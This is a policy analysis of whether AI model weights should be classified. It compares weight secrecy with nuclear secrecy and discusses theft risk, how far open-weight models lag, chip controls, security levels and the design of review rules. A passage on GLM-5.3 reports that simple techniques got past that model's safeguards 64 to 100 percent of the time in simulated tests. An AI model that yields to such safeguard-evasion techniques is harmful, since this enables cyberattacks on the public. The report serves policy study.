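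Such a law may pass even the strictest test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching negotiation and other peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark thinks the government could defend limits on open weights similarly, since a dangerous model also gives its users general help that they can use for violence.

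The 2026 arrangements do poorly on these four requirements. The 30-day limit on government previews is reasonably prompt, but the standards are classified, and the administration has published no procedure for challenging a refusal. In the June case, Anthropic lost access to its market first and had to satisfy the government afterwards. Admiral Inman's 1979 proposal for cryptography, which included prior court approval, would have met more of the requirements.

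## Which lessons from nuclear secrecy apply to AI weights

People who want to make AI research secret often compare it to nuclear physics. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, liken computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Weights have no obvious place in that comparison. They hold knowledge, as a bomb design does, but a thief can use them immediately, unlike a design. Some lessons from nuclear secrecy therefore apply to weights much better than others.

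### Defining what is secret

The Atomic Energy Act defines its secrets by subject. A physicist who studies the design of atomic weapons may not know which details the government has released, but she knows that she is working on weapons design. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance exactly what the model will be able to do. Training that makes it better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into software, and the company learns how much better by testing the result.

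A 2023 executive order tried to define which models are dangerous, and NTIA used its definition. A "dual-use foundation model" had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many subjects. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or be easy to modify so that it would. A developer can count parameters before training starts, but nobody can apply the rest of the definition until the model exists.

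*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that developers can greatly improve a finished model at low cost. A model that passes a safety test in March could therefore fail the same test in September if someone has found a better way to use it.

The closest nuclear precedent is the policy on new ways of enriching uranium, which lets research start openly and classifies it once a method shows "reasonable potential". A rule on weights could similarly take effect when a test finds that a model has a particular ability. The company would still have to secure the weights between training and testing, but they wouldn't need to be classified during that time.

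### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the essentials of the atomic bomb in a sketch and some data. Model weights are much bulkier. RAND (2024) noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the files run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read its weights, so a company can give them an interface for querying the model that makes the weights hard to copy.

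The methods for building AI models resemble a bomb design more than the weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe some of the most valuable methods as compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Many employees need to know them, and other laboratories can discover them independently. Most of the record on nuclear secrecy concerns this kind of information, so its lessons fit methods better than weights. Weights are more like enriched uranium, which the government protects mainly by controlling access to it.

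Stolen weights are also more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet scientists still had years of work to do after obtaining stolen documents. Someone who steals a model's weights needs enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the file. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Stolen methods, by contrast, help only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

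The distinction isn't perfect, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Selling access to a model also exposes some of its abilities to copying, since a rival can train its own model to imitate the answers, a process called distillation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Classifying the weights would not prevent distillation unless the government also restricted sales of access.

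### Owners and employees

In 1946 the government owned nearly all the information that Congress made secret and was the only customer for most of it. Private companies now own the weights of leading models and sell use of those models worldwide. Wartime secrecy orders did the most measurable damage to firms without government research contracts, which suggests that purely commercial AI companies would have more to lose than defense contractors.

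An inventor under a secrecy order often could not sell the invention at all, but a company can sell access to a model without showing anyone the weights. A secrecy rule that applied only to the weights file would therefore cost a closed developer fairly little. Open-weight developers would lose their whole method of distribution, and their customers would lose some benefits too. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights let organizations control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips those organizations would buy, but the advantage to customers is real.

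Requiring security clearances would cause more trouble than locking down servers. A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers originally came from China, though the share at any one company may differ. The Manhattan Project also relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, but they had few other places to do the work, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can join a startup or a foreign competitor.

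### How long a model stays ahead

An old bomb design would still work, which is the main argument for never letting nuclear secrets expire. Old weights still work too, but there is little point in hiding them once people can download an equally capable model. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and several groups now measure this.

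Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also compares overall ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), cover only hacking and related skills.

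| Source | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, American open-weight models only | Overall | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | Overall | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

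The best open model overall, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better one. Epoch AI found that the average gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so open models are not steadily closing it.

These figures are imperfect guides to what secrecy could gain. They leave out unreleased models, so the leaders' true lead may be longer. Foreign laboratories may also have unreleased models, and these could be closer to the American frontier than the ones they offer for download. In October 2026 China drafted export controls that CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw as a possible shift in Chinese policy. If Chinese companies published less, open models would fall further behind even if Chinese laboratories remained just as capable.

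The leading companies also kept their weights private without any classification rule, so the lags in the table are what ordinary commercial secrecy achieves. Classification could lengthen those lags only by preventing thefts, leaks or releases that would otherwise happen.

Secrecy might add little in some cases, such as that of Amazon's Ergo. When Amazon released it on December 1, Ergo was the best American open-weight model, with a score of 323 on the index that Raschka used. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available for almost four weeks. Keeping Ergo secret would have protected very little, unless it had some dangerous skill that an overall score would miss.

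A lead of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and the organizations it gave access to used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, was similarly good at building complete attacks about five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

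The restriction gave defenders useful time, and Anthropic imposed it without a classification law. But finding a weakness is only the first step. Another study on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### Chips and uranium

Mark and Scher's comparison of chips with fissile material is partly right. Developers need many advanced chips to train a leading model, and a government can restrict the sale of chips more easily than the spread of an idea. But chips have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium, so strict controls on them affect many more people.

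The quantity needed also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If C is the computing needed today, the amount needed after t months is roughly:

C × 2^(−t/8)

A training run that needs 16,000 chips today would need 8,000 after eight months and 2,000 after two years. Weapons designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but they can't keep halving the amount every eight months.

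Leading developers have increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year, so a country with few chips can reach today's level of ability and still fall further behind. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular dangerous ability from spreading. According to an essay in Just Security, export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads, because open models and the skills to adapt them are spread around the world.

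Chip controls do even less against theft, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need more chips, but a small group might need only a few copies. Controls on uranium still stop most people who get hold of a weapon design, whereas for AI the main point of control has to be the weights file itself.

### The case for secrecy by default

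The case for default classification is stronger for weights than for most of what the government now keeps secret. Nobody can undo a theft of weights, and RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing sources about models from Meta and Mistral. If the government classified weights only after proof that they were dangerous, they might be unprotected when a thief would most want them.

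This is a good reason to guard the file early, but marking it secret would not by itself protect it. Fuchs and Chelsea Manning both had authorized access to the secrets they passed on. Classification would add vetting and heavier penalties, which might deter some employees, but the threat of American prosecution is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

The risk of acting too late is a stronger argument, especially for open-weight models, because the government could not withdraw them as it did Anthropic's closed models in June 2026. A temporary hold would deal with this problem. The Energy Department's 2018 regulation already treats new nuclear information as secret while the department's director of classification, who has 90 days to decide, reviews it. A similar rule could stop a company from publishing untested weights for a fixed period without making them secret indefinitely.

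The record gives little support to the argument that an initial default of secrecy does little harm because officials can lift it later. Civilian reactor technology took 13 years to become fully open, even though the government wanted companies to use it. Agencies also rarely lift secrecy orders on inventions. Companies waiting to release a product would complain more loudly than historians waiting for documents, but the long delay over Conductron's radar-absorbing tiles suggests that complaints may not be enough to get secrecy lifted quickly.

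### The case against it

The same record supports the first objection to default secrecy, that defaults persist. Officials can expect blame for releasing dangerous weights, but probably not for delaying the release of harmless ones. The best counterexample is the Patent Office's mass release of secret inventions in 1945, but the end of the war gave officials an obvious date to lift the secrecy. Competition over AI has no such date, so a law would have to set one.

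Default secrecy could also make it harder for outsiders to study models and find their flaws. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research and proposes that developers assess each model's risk to decide how open to make it. Outside researchers already lack the weights of the leading closed models, so default secrecy would mainly deprive them of open ones.

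NTIA describes a compromise in which vetted researchers receive weights that the public does not. This would help established laboratories more than an unknown student with a good idea. The studies of patent secrecy found that long delays slow later invention, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a delay of a few months, because patent applications normally stayed unpublished for longer than that. Weights differ because a developer who was ready to post them could otherwise make them available the same day.

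The last major objection is that rivals will discover the methods anyway. The lag measurements support this, and so does the nuclear record, since spying probably saved the Soviet Union two years at most. But rediscovery matters less if defenders use the delay. They can repair software in five months, whereas nobody could have made cities safe from atomic bombs in that time. A secrecy rule without a plan for those months would achieve much less.

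### What happens when reviews fall behind

The effect of a default depends heavily on how fast officials can review what it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 50 new models a year and that officials start with no backlog and can review two a month, in order of arrival.

waiting after t years = (models entering per year − models reviewed per year) × t

After one year, 50 − 24 = 26 models are waiting. At two reviews a month, the wait for the newest model is 26 ÷ 2 = 13 months. After two years, 52 models are waiting and the wait is 26 months. By then, most of the waiting models would probably be less capable than ones anyone could download.

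| Rule | Waiting after one year | Waiting after two years | Longest wait for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 models a year, no expiry | 26 | 52 | 13 months after one year, 26 after two |
| 20 models a year, no expiry | Almost none | Almost none | About two weeks, if they arrive evenly |
| 50 models a year, six-month expiry | About 25 | About 25 | 6 months |

Narrowing the rule to 20 models a year removes the backlog, because officials can review 24. However, models may not arrive evenly. If companies finished all 20 in the same week, the last would wait ten months for review, so even a narrow rule requires some spare capacity.

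If secrecy instead expired after six months unless officials renewed it, no company would wait longer than that without a decision. But officials would still review only 24 models a year, so secrecy for about 26 others would expire without review. If two of every 50 models were dangerous and officials reviewed them in random order, about one of those 26 would be dangerous.

Officials could reduce that risk by reviewing the most worrying models first. But if renewing secrecy took only a signature, they could abuse that power by renewing all 26 and recreate the original queue. Expiry works only if each renewal requires a finding about the particular model, and it works best when the secrecy rule is narrow enough to leave few models unreviewed.

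### Requiring protection without classification

The government could require companies to guard weights without restricting what anyone says about them. Such a rule could use the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts. Each level is matched to a more capable kind of attacker than the last. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs and untargeted attacks. SL5 should withstand the most capable intelligence services, whose operations can last for years and combine hacking with recruited employees and tampered equipment.

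RAND suggested that companies might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. This would provide the early protection that supporters of default classification want.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to methods, which have their own five levels. In their example, a company protects its weights at level 4 but its methods only at level 2. Level 2 for methods means ordinary good practice. At level 3, the company also runs programs to detect disloyal employees and divides up its networks. Levels 4 and 5 can require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and may be impossible to reach without government help.

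At the top levels, protecting methods starts to look like classification. Protecting weights is less intrusive. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would affect only the small groups who work directly with the full weights of leading models. Nevo also warned that nobody knew how to connect a system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its secrets, including the weights. A company that wanted the highest protection might have to stop serving customers from the computers that hold the weights.

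RAND's security levels rest on expert judgment. RAND did not test whether a company at SL4 would keep out the attackers that level describes, so a regulator would need to test companies' defenses as well as check them against a list of measures.

In 2026 most of these choices still belonged to the companies. RAND cited policies from Anthropic and OpenAI that match safeguards to a model's abilities, but the companies can revise those policies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, criticizes letting developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that federal agencies write a common hazard scale within six months, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards at each level and independent examiners inside the companies. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President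 Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged the federal government to stop treating laboratory security as a private business decision.

The federal government did more about model releases than about model security. The June 2026 presidential memo on guarding models gave instructions to agencies, and the review of new models was voluntary. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from that review. Mozilla adds that Washington debated banning open weights that summer and decided against it. The exemption is risky in principle because nobody can recall open weights after they are released. It matters less while American open models trail both closed models and the best downloadable Chinese models.

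### Five design features

If Congress wanted a secrecy rule for weights anyway, the nuclear record offers evidence on several ways to limit it, with the most support for a narrow scope. The Energy Department's review in the 1990s recommended "higher fences" around 137 topics and less secrecy elsewhere, and the queue example shows why coverage matters. But a narrow rule may not stay narrow. With the computing power used in training growing fivefold a year, a fixed computing threshold that covers 20 models at first could soon cover 50. Congress could instead exempt any model that is no better at dangerous tasks than one people can already download. Nuclear officials already consider how widely information is known when they decide whether to release it.

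The rule should also specify in writing what triggers it, so that developers know when it applies to them. The 1998 regulation gave private nuclear researchers some certainty by requiring a signed determination, but the unpublished 2026 review of AI models gives developers little. Officials could keep their test questions secret and still publish which abilities count and what happens if a model scores high.

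The lag measurements suggest an expiry date of six months to a year, far shorter than the 10 or 25 years usual for ordinary secrets. An expiry date can fail if agencies routinely renew secrecy, as they do with invention secrecy orders. Renewal should require new evidence, including a comparison with the best models available at the time. A few models might still warrant longer secrecy, for example if they had a skill in designing biological weapons that no open model shared.

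An independent appeals panel would probably correct many mistakes, as the government's existing panel has done for ordinary secrets, but it would have to work much faster. An appeal that took even six months would be nearly useless to a company whose model was three months ahead of its rivals. The new panel would need a deadline of weeks, its own technical staff and a rule that secrecy ends if the government fails to make its case in time. That rule carries some danger, but without it an agency could keep the secrecy in place by delaying.

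Publishing the costs has the weakest record of the five. Spending on classification kept rising during the two decades the government published it, and the totals left out effects such as delayed research and lost sales. For weights, the government could report how many models it was holding, how long it had held each one and how many it released without finding any danger. Those figures would not reveal how the models worked, and Congress could tie the program's funding to them.
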